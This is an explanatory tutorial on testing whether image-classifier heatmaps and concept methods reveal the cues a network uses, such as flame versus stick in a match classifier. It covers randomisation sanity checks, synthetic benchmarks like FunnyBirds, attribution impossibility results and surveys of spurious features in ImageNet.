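| Photograph | Fire | Orange colour | Bright spot on dark | Dark background | Fire in the dark |
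|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning match at night | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Burning match in daylight | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Orange traffic cone in daylight | no | yes | no | no | no |
| White lamp in a dark room | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Dark room with nothing lit | no | no | no | yes | no |

Each column has a different pattern, so the results can distinguish all five. Most people would collect the kind of photograph in the first row, which gives the same result in every column. Several dozen photographs of each kind would be better than one, and a real detector's results may well fall between two columns. The "flame" detector in the traffic light case would presumably have matched the "dark background" column.

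If the concept vector was built from example photographs, the tester should rebuild it from a second probe dataset, perhaps of campfires and gas hobs, and repeat the test. If one version responds only to candles and the other to all fire, the concept needs a narrower name or better examples.

A heatmap can also help check a concept's label, since a flame concept should be active at the flame. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SL-CBM* for networks that predict named concepts, then use them to choose a class. On a collection where people had outlined each attribute, the concept heatmaps overlapped the outlines by only 5 to 17%, even for a network designed to improve this overlap. Coarse heatmaps probably explain some of the mismatch. Ozdemir and colleagues had a better result with EZPC, where the hottest point for "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of photographs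 of indigo buntings. However, they tested only one concept that was present and one that was absent.

### Removing the concept to see whether the score moves

To test whether a correctly named concept affects the label, someone can remove it from the activations and run the rest of the network. If $v$ is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and $\bar a$ is the average list of activations for photographs without the concept, the edited activations are

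$$a' = a - \bigl[(a-\bar a)\cdot v\bigr]\,v$$

In the invented layer with the flame vector (0.8, 0.6), suppose $a$ is (4, 2) and $\bar a$ is (1, 1). The photograph then has 3 units more flame than average, and removing those 3 units changes the activations to (1.6, 0.2). If the rest of the network is a weighted sum with weights 3 and −1, the matchstick score falls by 5.4.

The tester should compare this result with the effect of removing a random direction by the same amount, which shows how much any disturbance would lower the score. Removing the flame vector from photographs of unlit matches should change the score little, and a large drop would suggest that the vector partly represents the stick. As with masking, the tester should also record the scores of rival classes such as candle.

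Ozdemir and colleagues tested EZPC in this way on 5,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They subtracted the largest concept contributions from the class score and checked whether the predicted class changed.

| Concepts removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 16.9% |
| 10 chosen at random | 1.4% |

They conclude that CLIP uses these concepts to make its decisions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the gap between 16.9% and 1.4%. Subtracting the largest positive numbers from a sum is bound to lower it more than subtracting ten random ones out of thousands. They also removed the concepts only from EZPC's reconstruction of the score, not from CLIP itself. EZPC and CLIP chose the same label for 92.9% of photographs in this test, but for only 72.4% with all 1,000 classes.

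The test also doesn't check the concepts' names. If someone swapped the labels "flame" and "darkness", every figure in the table would stay the same. Some of EZPC's names look wrong. Its concepts for the cardinal, a red bird, included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. Its concepts for a photograph of the sea included a hammock, though the photograph didn't show one.

Training also moves each concept's direction away from CLIP's own direction for the phrase. The average cosine between the two is 0.65, which Ozdemir and colleagues take as a sign that the concepts keep their meaning. But two different phrases in CLIP have an average cosine of 0.69, so 0.65 is weak evidence that the direction for "flame" still stands for flames. Brzozowski and Chung describe the same problem with autoencoders, where vectors that share a large common part look similar whatever they represent. Subtracting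 the average vector before comparing directions would be more informative, and running CLIP on burning matches in daylight would test the label directly.

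## Testing whether a heatmap method reports what the model uses

An edge detector marks where the brightness of a picture changes sharply. It uses no neural network or training data, but its output can look very much like a heatmap. For a photograph of a burning match, it would outline the flame and the stick, and many viewers would accept the result as an explanation of the label. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps with edge detector output on ImageNet photographs and concluded that looking at heatmaps is a poor way to judge the method that made them. They proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct heatmap.

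### Randomising the weights or the labels

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap for the same photograph. The network can no longer recognise anything, so a method that depends on what the network learned should produce a very different map. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and also individually.

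For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | What happened to the heatmaps | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changed a lot | pass |
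| Grad-CAM | changed | pass |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changed with random weights | fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | signs changed, but the object stayed visible | mixed |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it goes back through the layers. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified produced different heatmaps when the model's weights were randomised.

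The results are mixed because both methods multiply by pixel values. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are. An invented row of four pixels shows the effect.

| Invented pixels | Background | Background | Digit | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
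| Gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Product, trained network | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Product, random network | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the pixels in two maps agrees, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For the two rows of products, it is −1 if the program keeps the signs, so the maps pass the test, and 0.78 if it removes them, so the same maps fail. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would have the same problem on a photograph of a match in the dark, because almost everything in the picture except the match is black.

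### Objections to the randomisation tests

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how the tester compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the methods that pass. But when they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, to compare maps from Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar as those of guided backpropagation.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) identify a flaw in SSIM itself. For a patch from map $A$ and the same patch from map $B$, the index multiplies two factors. One compares the average heat and is at most 1. The other compares the patterns:

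$$s = \frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here $k$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero and $s$ is close to zero, which makes the index very small. With invented variances of 0.04 and $k = 0.0009$, $s$ is about 0.01. A program that ignored the network and coloured the pixels at random would therefore get an excellent score. The scoring also favours plain gradients, because they tend to be noisy.

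Their second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. They found this in VGG16 when they randomised everything above layer 12. In ResNet-34, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so information can bypass a randomised layer. The class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, and a faithful heatmap should reflect that correlation.

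Binder and colleagues also ran a masking test that replaced patches of the photograph with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test. Several of the researchers had helped develop relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the result. The argument about noise doesn't depend on this experiment because it follows from the formula.

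Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it, and their heatmaps can look alike even if the method is sound. They designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the obvious one. In one task, each picture joined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. They trained a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

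Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps and no scores, which is weak evidence alone, but with the results of Binder and colleagues it is enough to reject the claim that guided backpropagation is always insensitive to the model. Passing the test doesn't establish much either. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient × input and relevance propagation pass by using the gradients of all the class scores instead of one and setting some pixels to zero. Still, a method that fails on the user's own network and task is a poor choice, because its map would look the same whatever the network had learned.

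### Small changes to the photograph

Another test slightly alters the photograph rather than the network. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice can drastically alter gradient-based heatmaps without changing the label, as Myana and colleagues recount. In 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues used such changes to make the heatmap resemble a picture of their choice. They traced the weakness to the strong curvature of the network's output, which lets gradients differ greatly between nearly identical photographs.

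Someone could hide a cue by altering a photograph of a match so that the label stays "matchstick" but the heatmap highlights the flame instead of the background. Ordinary noise can also change the map. On photographs of pets, one measure of how much a small change alters the map was 0.60 for Integrated Gradients with a ResNet-50, 0.19 for Guided Integrated Gradients and 0.09 for SmoothGrad.

An unstable heatmap may still be accurate, because the small change may have altered how the network reached the label. For their own method, Myana and colleagues split the change in the map into two parts. One comes from a change in how the network's output rises between the black baseline and the photograph, and a faithful map should show it. The other comes from gradients that shift credit between pixels, and their method is designed to reduce it. Most stability scores combine the two, so an accurate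 heatmap can score badly.

### Pictures with a known answer

Researchers can test a heatmap method more directly by building pictures or networks for which they know the correct heatmap. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "correct": marking the feature that determines the label in the data, and marking the feature that the trained model uses. Researchers can only tell whether a heatmap is faithful by comparing it with the second.

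In an older benchmark, the heatmap scored as correct may not show what the network uses. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, drew artificial cells in ten classes and tested nine heatmap methods on three networks. Some round cells have a bar across them and others don't. For a plain round cell, the "correct" heatmap gives the border a value of 0.9 and the interior 0.4. But a network could recognise this class by the absence of a bar, and a heatmap that accurately highlighted the empty middle would then lose points. SMERF, a framework that Joon Sik Kim, Gregory Plumb and Ameet Talwalkar published in 2021, addresses this by controlling how the network reasons as well as what the pictures contain. Tests with it revealed serious limitations in the heatmap methods of the time.

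Another common test arranges photographs of different classes in a grid, asks for the heatmap of one class, and measures how much heat falls on the matching photograph. Heat on the other photographs is not necessarily an error, because the network may have used them too. DiFull, which Sukrut Rao, Moritz Böhle and Bernt Schiele introduced in 2022, rules this out by processing the photographs separately. Only one of them can then affect the class score, so any heat elsewhere is an error. The test on the VGG16 that could not use the bottom of the image, which Grad-CAM failed and HiResCAM passed, works on the same principle. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that grid tests check only where the heat is, not whether the amounts are right.

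Researchers can also plant the cue. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained a network to give particular wrong labels whenever a photograph contained one of 12 triggers, such as a small printed patch. They then tried 16 attribution tools, which often failed to identify the trigger even on photographs that contained it. This is a serious failure, because spotting an unwanted cue is one of the main reasons to make a heatmap.

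Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The colour, angle, size and position of each shape were random, and all six classes used the same backgrounds. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so they must have used the shapes. The researchers applied ten heatmap methods and compared each map $L$ with a map $G$ of the shape's pixels:

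$$\text{similarity} = \frac{L\cdot G}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}$$

The backgrounds can't help the network here, but the network may use only part of the shape. Suppose it recognises triangles by their corners, which make up a quarter of each triangle's pixels. A heatmap that marked exactly the corners would score 0.5, while one that covered the whole triangle and an equal area of irrelevant background would score 0.71.

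### FunnyBirds and its removable parts

The benchmark closest to the question of flame or stick is *FunnyBirds*, a set of computer-drawn birds. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. They chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species and drew 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with random objects in the background.

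Because the birds are drawings, a program can redraw one without its beak and leave no grey patch. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts, each labelled with every species that has all the remaining parts. A bird without a beak therefore resembles pictures the network was trained on, which avoids the main weakness of masking.

The tests on FunnyBirds measure three things:

- **Completeness:** whether the highlighted parts are enough to keep the label, whether removing them changes it, and whether the heatmap leaves irrelevant parts dark.
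- **Correctness:** whether the parts with more heat are those whose removal lowers the class score more.
- **Contrastivity:** whether the heat moves to the right parts when the user asks about a different species.

For correctness, the program adds up the heat on each of the five parts and calculates the rank correlation $\rho_n$ between these totals and the measured drops in the class score for picture $n$. The published score is

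$$\text{SD} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

so a heatmap unrelated to the true order gets 0.5. In the table below, the last three columns convert these scores back to average correlations, so that 0 means no relation. The results for SmoothGrad, Guided Integrated Gradients and the entropy-regularised method come from Myana and colleagues (2026), and the rest from Hesse and colleagues.

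| Method | Completeness, ResNet-50 | Contrastivity, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, VGG16 | Correlation, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
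| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

On ResNet-50, these methods are fairly good at finding parts that matter but poor at showing which part matters more. A method with an average correlation of 0.18 would rank just two parts, such as a flame and a stick, correctly 59% of the time. Hesse and colleagues also name correctness as the weak point of all the methods they tested.

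The test itself may partly explain the low correlations. A few parts are probably enough to identify most of the 50 species, so the network can often recognise a bird with any single part missing. Removing a part then lowers the score only slightly, and the order of the drops may be mostly accidental. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time treats the network as if it processed each part separately, which it may not do.

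Small differences in the table mean little, because when Hesse and colleagues retrained the same kind of network, its correctness score changed by up to 0.03, or 0.06 as a correlation. The entropy-regularised method's lead over ordinary Integrated Gradients is within that range on ResNet-50 (0.04) but outside it on the vision transformer (0.23).

Removing the signs made Integrated Gradients worse at telling species apart. On ResNet-50, its contrastivity fell from 0.98 to 0.86, probably because negative values help mark the parts that count against a species.

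BagNet had the highest overall score, 0.90. This network processes small patches of the picture separately and adds up their evidence, and its heatmap shows the patch scores directly. Ordinary networks combine parts in more complicated ways, which Hesse and colleagues suggest a heatmap may oversimplify.

### Why the tests rank methods differently

Guided backpropagation fails one randomisation test, passes another and does well when Binder and colleagues cover parts of the photograph. SmoothGrad came last when Myana and colleagues revealed pixels in order of heat, but it ranks near the top for the vision transformer on FunnyBirds. SmoothGrad's results probably differ because revealing pixels one by one depends on the exact order of thousands of scattered values, whereas FunnyBirds adds up the heat over a whole wing or tail, so much of the scatter cancels out.

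Each test also rewards a different property, and a useless or misleading heatmap can have that property too.

| Test | What it rewards | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights or labels | a map that changes with the network | random noise scores well |
| Small changes to the photograph | a map that stays the same | a constant map scores perfectly |
| Keeping only the highlighted area | a map that preserves the class probability | a map that highlights nearly everything scores well |
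| Overlap with a planted shape | a map of the whole shape | a network may use only part of it |
| Removing one part at a time | the right order of parts | spare parts hide each other's effects |

Domeniconi and colleagues demonstrated the third problem on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Average Drop, a popular score, measures how far the class probability falls when the photograph is multiplied by the heatmap. They tested a fake heatmap with a value of 0.5 at every pixel except two. Multiplying by this heatmap only dims the photograph, so the networks could still recognise most objects, and the fake heatmap scored about as well as real methods.

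They then checked which scores agreed with the known answers on the *Where's Waldo?* pictures and FunnyBirds. Average Drop agreed least on both, and ROAD did much better. ROAD removes pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the hottest and the other with the coolest, and compares the effects on the network's confidence. It can detect a flat map because removing that map's "hottest" pixels has no more effect than removing its "coolest". The researchers' own score, ARCC, combines ROAD with two other measures. It did best on the *Where's Waldo?* pictures and about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds.

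### The impossibility theorem

Better methods can't remove every error of this kind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness here also covers methods that average over several baselines. Linearity means that when the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the usual Shapley methods have both properties.

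Three invented networks show the problem. Each has a single input, the brightness of the flame, which is 0.9 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline.

| Invented network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1.0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Any complete method must give the flame an attribution of 4 in all three networks, because the score rises by a total of 4 from the baseline. The attribution therefore can't show which network is being explained, even though a slightly brighter flame would raise the score in network A, leave it unchanged in B and lower it in C.

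The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. Suppose a user has to choose between two descriptions of how the score responds to a feature near its present value, such as "rises" and "falls", and knows only the attributions. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of a right answer when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Both guarantees must hold for every network under consideration. Then

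$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit. The proof's two main assumptions are that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the networks under consideration include some that follow straight-line segments outside that range. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

So a positive attribution for the flame doesn't guarantee that a brighter flame would raise the matchstick score, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the flame has no effect. The theorem also applies to groups of features, so adding up the attributions over the whole flame doesn't avoid the problem.

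The theorem is about what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image collections. On images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP (a widely used Shapley method), plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, which hardly affect the output on their own, so for a region as large as a flame they are weaker evidence than the theorem.

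Despite the theorem, Integrated Gradients still divides up the rise from the baseline as defined, and plain gradients still reliably describe the effect of sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't cover replacing the flame with the baseline itself, because the first assumption then fails. The attribution can still be wrong in that case, as the earlier score $\min(\text{flame}+\text{stick},\,1)$ shows, because removing just one part leaves the score unchanged.

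The user can also run the network on altered images. If a feature can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$, and the output never changes faster than a rate $L$, then $n$ random trials detect the effect with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, for instance, 22 trials detect the effect 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several pixels vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 runs in an example with ten pixels. Treating the flame as one part with a few possible states, such as lit, dimmed and absent, keeps the number manageable.

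*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature its own number fails even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues requires networks that can represent fairly complicated functions. The earlier invented score flame × stick illustrates the difficulty. Removing either part removes the whole score, so each part should get all the credit, but the credits then add up to twice the score. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes assigning numbers to groups of features, which would allow a single number for "flame and stick together".

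### Whether results on built pictures carry over to photographs

The main objection to benchmarks such as FunnyBirds is that a method may work on drawings but fail on photographs. A drawn bird has five separate parts, and the background contains no information about the species. A network trained on ImageNet photographs can use texture, the background, or scattered pixels near the border.

Hesse and colleagues accept that their birds don't fully represent natural images, but argue that a method should at least be able to explain a network in this simple setting. They recommend testing on photographs as well. They also tried textured parts and real backgrounds, which hardly affected the results because the networks learned to ignore them. This is only partly reassuring, since networks trained on photographs often use the background.

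*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) offers some evidence that results can carry over. The method compares a network's outputs for an image and an altered copy while gradually revealing both. It records whether the difference between the outputs agrees with the final difference, opposes it, or disappears by the end. Lei You first trained networks on drawings of objects in which the wall colour went with the label, then reversed that association and measured how much accuracy fell. Across 52 saved versions of the networks, DECAF's measure of reliance on the wall correlated with this fall at 0.936.

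The next test used photographs in which only the background changes. It compared cases where the networks reacted equally strongly but behaved differently in separate measurements. DECAF's largest component matched the measured behaviour in 96.4% of cases, against 35.0% for the strength of the reaction alone. DECAF also outperformed the general-purpose heatmap methods it was compared with on FunnyBirds and ImageNet. These are good results, but they come from the method's developer and give little indication of how Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients would carry over.

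The FunnyBirds results give a stronger reason for caution, because the ranking of methods changes with the network. Integrated Gradients has a higher correlation than RISE on ResNet-50 but a much lower one on the vision transformer, even though both networks were trained on the same drawings. A ranking from drawings is therefore unlikely to hold for every classifier of photographs. Failing badly on synthetic pictures is more informative than succeeding, because real photographs are unlikely to make the task easier.

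Someone could build a benchmark much closer to the question about the match. They would draw matches, candles and nails with removable flames and sticks, and include pictures with missing parts in the training set, as Hesse and colleagues did. They would then train three copies of the classifier, each starting from its ImageNet weights. Only the flame would reveal the class in the first copy's training pictures, only the stick would in the second's, and the third copy would need both.

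The tester should confirm what each copy uses by removing the parts, then make heatmaps of the same drawing of a burning match for all three copies. A method that highlights the whole match every time would be useless for this question, even if its maps looked convincing. A method that highlights the flame for the first copy, the stick for the second and both for the third would be reasonable to use on the original classifier, as long as covering the flame and the stick in real photographs gives the same answer.

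## Deciding whether the flame is a legitimate cue or a shortcut

Masking, concept tests and a well-tested heatmap can together show that a classifier uses the flame to recognise matches. But no test of the network can settle whether it should, because that depends on what "matchstick" means and which photographs the classifier will have to label.

A flame can be good evidence of a match, even though matches can be unlit and most flames come from other things. In a hypothetical photo library, 60% of the match photographs contain a flame, compared with 1% of the other photographs. A flame is then 60 times as common with a match as without one, and a good classifier would use it. In a candle shop's catalogue, where 60% of the match photographs but 80% of the others contain a flame, a flame is slight evidence against a match.

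Whether the flame is a legitimate cue also depends on what the classifier is for. A classifier used to find unused matches in parcels has to recognise them without a flame, so relying on a flame would be a shortcut. The flame is the right cue for an alarm that should go off only when a match is burning.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Salient ImageNet* distinguishes core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious ones. The same feature can be core for one class but not for another. Moayeri and colleagues give the example of a flower detector, which is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

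By this definition the flame is spurious for "matchstick", whatever the classifier is for, because it isn't always part of the object. The definition is easy to apply but rather strict. It also excludes the coloured head, which burns away, and a classifier that used only the stick couldn't tell a match from a toothpick.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* distinguishes three degrees, which are more useful here.

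| Term | Meaning | What it would mean for the flame |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | the feature often appears with the object, but also without it | some photographs show burning matches and others show candles |
| Spurious | the classifier has learned to treat the feature as a sign of the class | a flame raises the matchstick score |
| Harmful | the feature alone is enough for the label | the classifier labels a campfire "matchstick" |

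Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context to become more confident, so a spurious feature isn't always a problem. But their definition of harm covers only false positives, such as mistaking a campfire for a match. A classifier that never makes that mistake might still miss half of all unlit matches because they have no flame.

### Testing the class with four kinds of photograph

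To check for both kinds of mistake, the tester can collect 100 photographs in each of four categories and count how many in each category the classifier labels "matchstick".

| Photographs | Labelled "matchstick" (invented) | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lit matches | 90 | how well the classifier does with both parts |
| Unlit matches | 55 | how well it does without a flame |
| Other flames, such as candles and campfires | 8 | how often a flame alone is enough |
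| Other sticks, such as toothpicks and nails | 21 | how often a stick alone is enough |

The classifier recognises 35 percentage points more of the lit matches than of the unlit ones. The 95% interval for this gap is

$$0.35 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.35 \pm 0.11$$

or about 24 to 46 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 20 photographs of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 10 to 60 points.

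How much the gap matters depends on the photographs the classifier will process. If 80% of the matches are lit, it will recognise 83% of them overall. If only 5% are lit, it will recognise 57%.

The low count for other flames may understate the flame's effect. A flame could raise the matchstick score in a photograph of a candle, but the label will still be "candle" if the candle score is higher. The tester should therefore record the scores and include flames that don't belong to any class on the list.

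Neuhaus and colleagues compare probabilities using the AUC, which here is the chance that a random photograph of the object gets a higher probability for the class than a random photograph showing only the cue. A value of 1 means the classifier always ranks the object higher, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel many images. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, one ConvNeXt had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". Its AUC was high because it gave the real quills even higher probabilities. Both the AUC and the share of wrong labels are therefore worth reporting.

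### Lit photographs also tend to be darker

People often photograph burning matches in the dark because the flame shows up better, so the 35-point gap could come from the background. For example, a classifier that ignores flames completely could still produce a gap if it recognises every match on a dark background but only half of those on a bright one.

| Invented results | Dark background | Bright background | Total recognised |
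|---|---|---|---|
| Lit matches | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90 of 100 |
| Unlit matches | 10 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 55 of 100 |

The totals are the same as before, even though the flame has no effect. More photographs of the same kind would narrow the interval around 35 points but would not correct the mistake.

Moayeri and colleagues compare accuracy on existing photographs with strong and weak spurious cues. Their method has the same weakness, because photographs with a strong cue may also differ from the others in lighting, distance or the size of the object.

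Pairs of photographs that differ only in the flame avoid this problem. The tester fixes the camera in place and uses a lamp bright enough that the flame adds little light to the scene. The tester then photographs the burning match, blows it out, and photographs it again once the smoke has cleared. A fresh match would be a worse comparison because its head is still coloured. A third photograph, taken before striking the match, would show whether the coloured head affects the classification.

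Suppose the tester makes 100 such pairs.

| Invented results for 100 pairs | Unlit match recognised | Unlit match missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lit match recognised | 70 | 18 |
| Lit match missed | 4 | 8 |

The classifier recognises 88 lit matches and 74 unlit ones, a gap of 14 points. Only the pairs with different results contribute to the gap. If $b$ is the number in which the classifier recognised only the lit match, $c$ the number in which it recognised only the unlit one, and $n$ the number of pairs, the interval is

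$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or about 5 to 23 points. In this example the flame does help, but by much less than the first test suggested. The rest of the original gap probably came from other differences between the two sets of photographs.

The tester should repeat the pairs with several kinds of match and background, because a flame might help only when the stick is hard to see. An image editor could produce the pairs faster, but it might also change other parts of the image.

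### Arms, copyright tags and noodles

One way to find unexpected cues is to generate pictures of what a network recognises. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google did this for ImageNet classes by starting from random noise and adjusting it until a network classified it as the chosen object. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network's training images may never have included a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

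Generating pictures is a good way to notice unexpected cues. Arms in the pictures generated for "dumbbell" show that the network associates the two, but not that it needs arms to recognise a dumbbell. It might still recognise one lying on the floor, which can be tested with a photograph.

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a classifier of an older design that recognised horses. Their heatmaps highlighted a copyright tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the label changed to "horse". The tag was clearly a shortcut, since it has nothing to do with horses and would not help identify them in photographs from another source.

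In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) looked for cues across a whole network. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They placed similar activations close together on a map, averaged neighbouring ones, and generated a picture for each average. To compare two classes, they arranged the pictures by how strongly each one supported one class over the other. When they compared "wok" with "frying pan", noodles appeared on the "wok" side.

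The researchers then tested such cues by pasting ten small pictures, or patches, into 1,000 photographs each. The label changed to the intended class in about 40% of cases, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. A patch might also work by covering evidence for the original class, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise. OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the project with Google, reports that noodles in the corner fooled the network 45% of the time and that some other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time.

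The patches worked for different reasons. Noodles probably appeared more often with woks than with frying pans in the training photographs. Baseballs don't usually appear with sharks, but a baseball still changed "grey whale" to "great white shark". The researchers found that one detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

If pasting a flame into a photograph changes the label from "nail" to "matchstick", the reason may be that flames often accompany matches in the training photographs, or that a detector for something else, such as a red match head, also responds to flames. Adding photographs of unlit matches to the training set would address the first problem but might not help with the second. The patches' success rates come from one network, and the researchers chose the patches by hand, so the rates don't show how common such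 cues are.

### Surveys of shortcuts in ImageNet

Two research groups have searched ImageNet more systematically. *Salient ImageNet* originally covered 232 classes and the five most important detectors for each. Annotators judged 160 of the 1,160 class-detector pairs to be spurious. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), they judged all five detectors spurious.

High accuracy can hide this kind of reliance. A ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of a selection of ImageNet's training photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, whereas adding noise to a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

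Moayeri and colleagues extended the survey to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 combinations were spurious, almost the same proportion as in the original survey. The extended survey includes the matchstick class. The earlier noise test on matches treated the flame as a spurious cue, although the test couldn't fully separate the flame from the match head.

Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful features. They started with the products of each detector's output and its weight for the class, and used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which these vary among the class's training photographs. Each component $l$ then adds an amount $\alpha_l$ to the class score:

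$$S_c(x) = \bar S_c + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

Here $\bar S_c$ is the average score of class $c$ on its own training photographs. For each component, the researchers altered a plain grey image to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. If the result showed a bird feeder but no bird, and the network confidently labelled it "hummingbird", the feeder was probably a harmful feature. One person inspected ten components for every class, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the findings. The two agreed on 322 features in 233 classes.

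The feeder was fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and partly visible in another 15%. A network could therefore learn the flame as a cue for matches even if most photographs of matches didn't show one.

For 100 of the features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 real photographs each that show the cue without the object. Examples in the supplement include American flags without a flagpole, tennis courts without a racket and waterfalls without a dam. These photographs are better evidence than masking that the cue alone is enough to trigger the label, because nothing in them is artificial. But the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already mislabelled. The collection is therefore useful for comparing classifiers, but not for estimating how often a random photograph of a flag would be mistaken for a flagpole.

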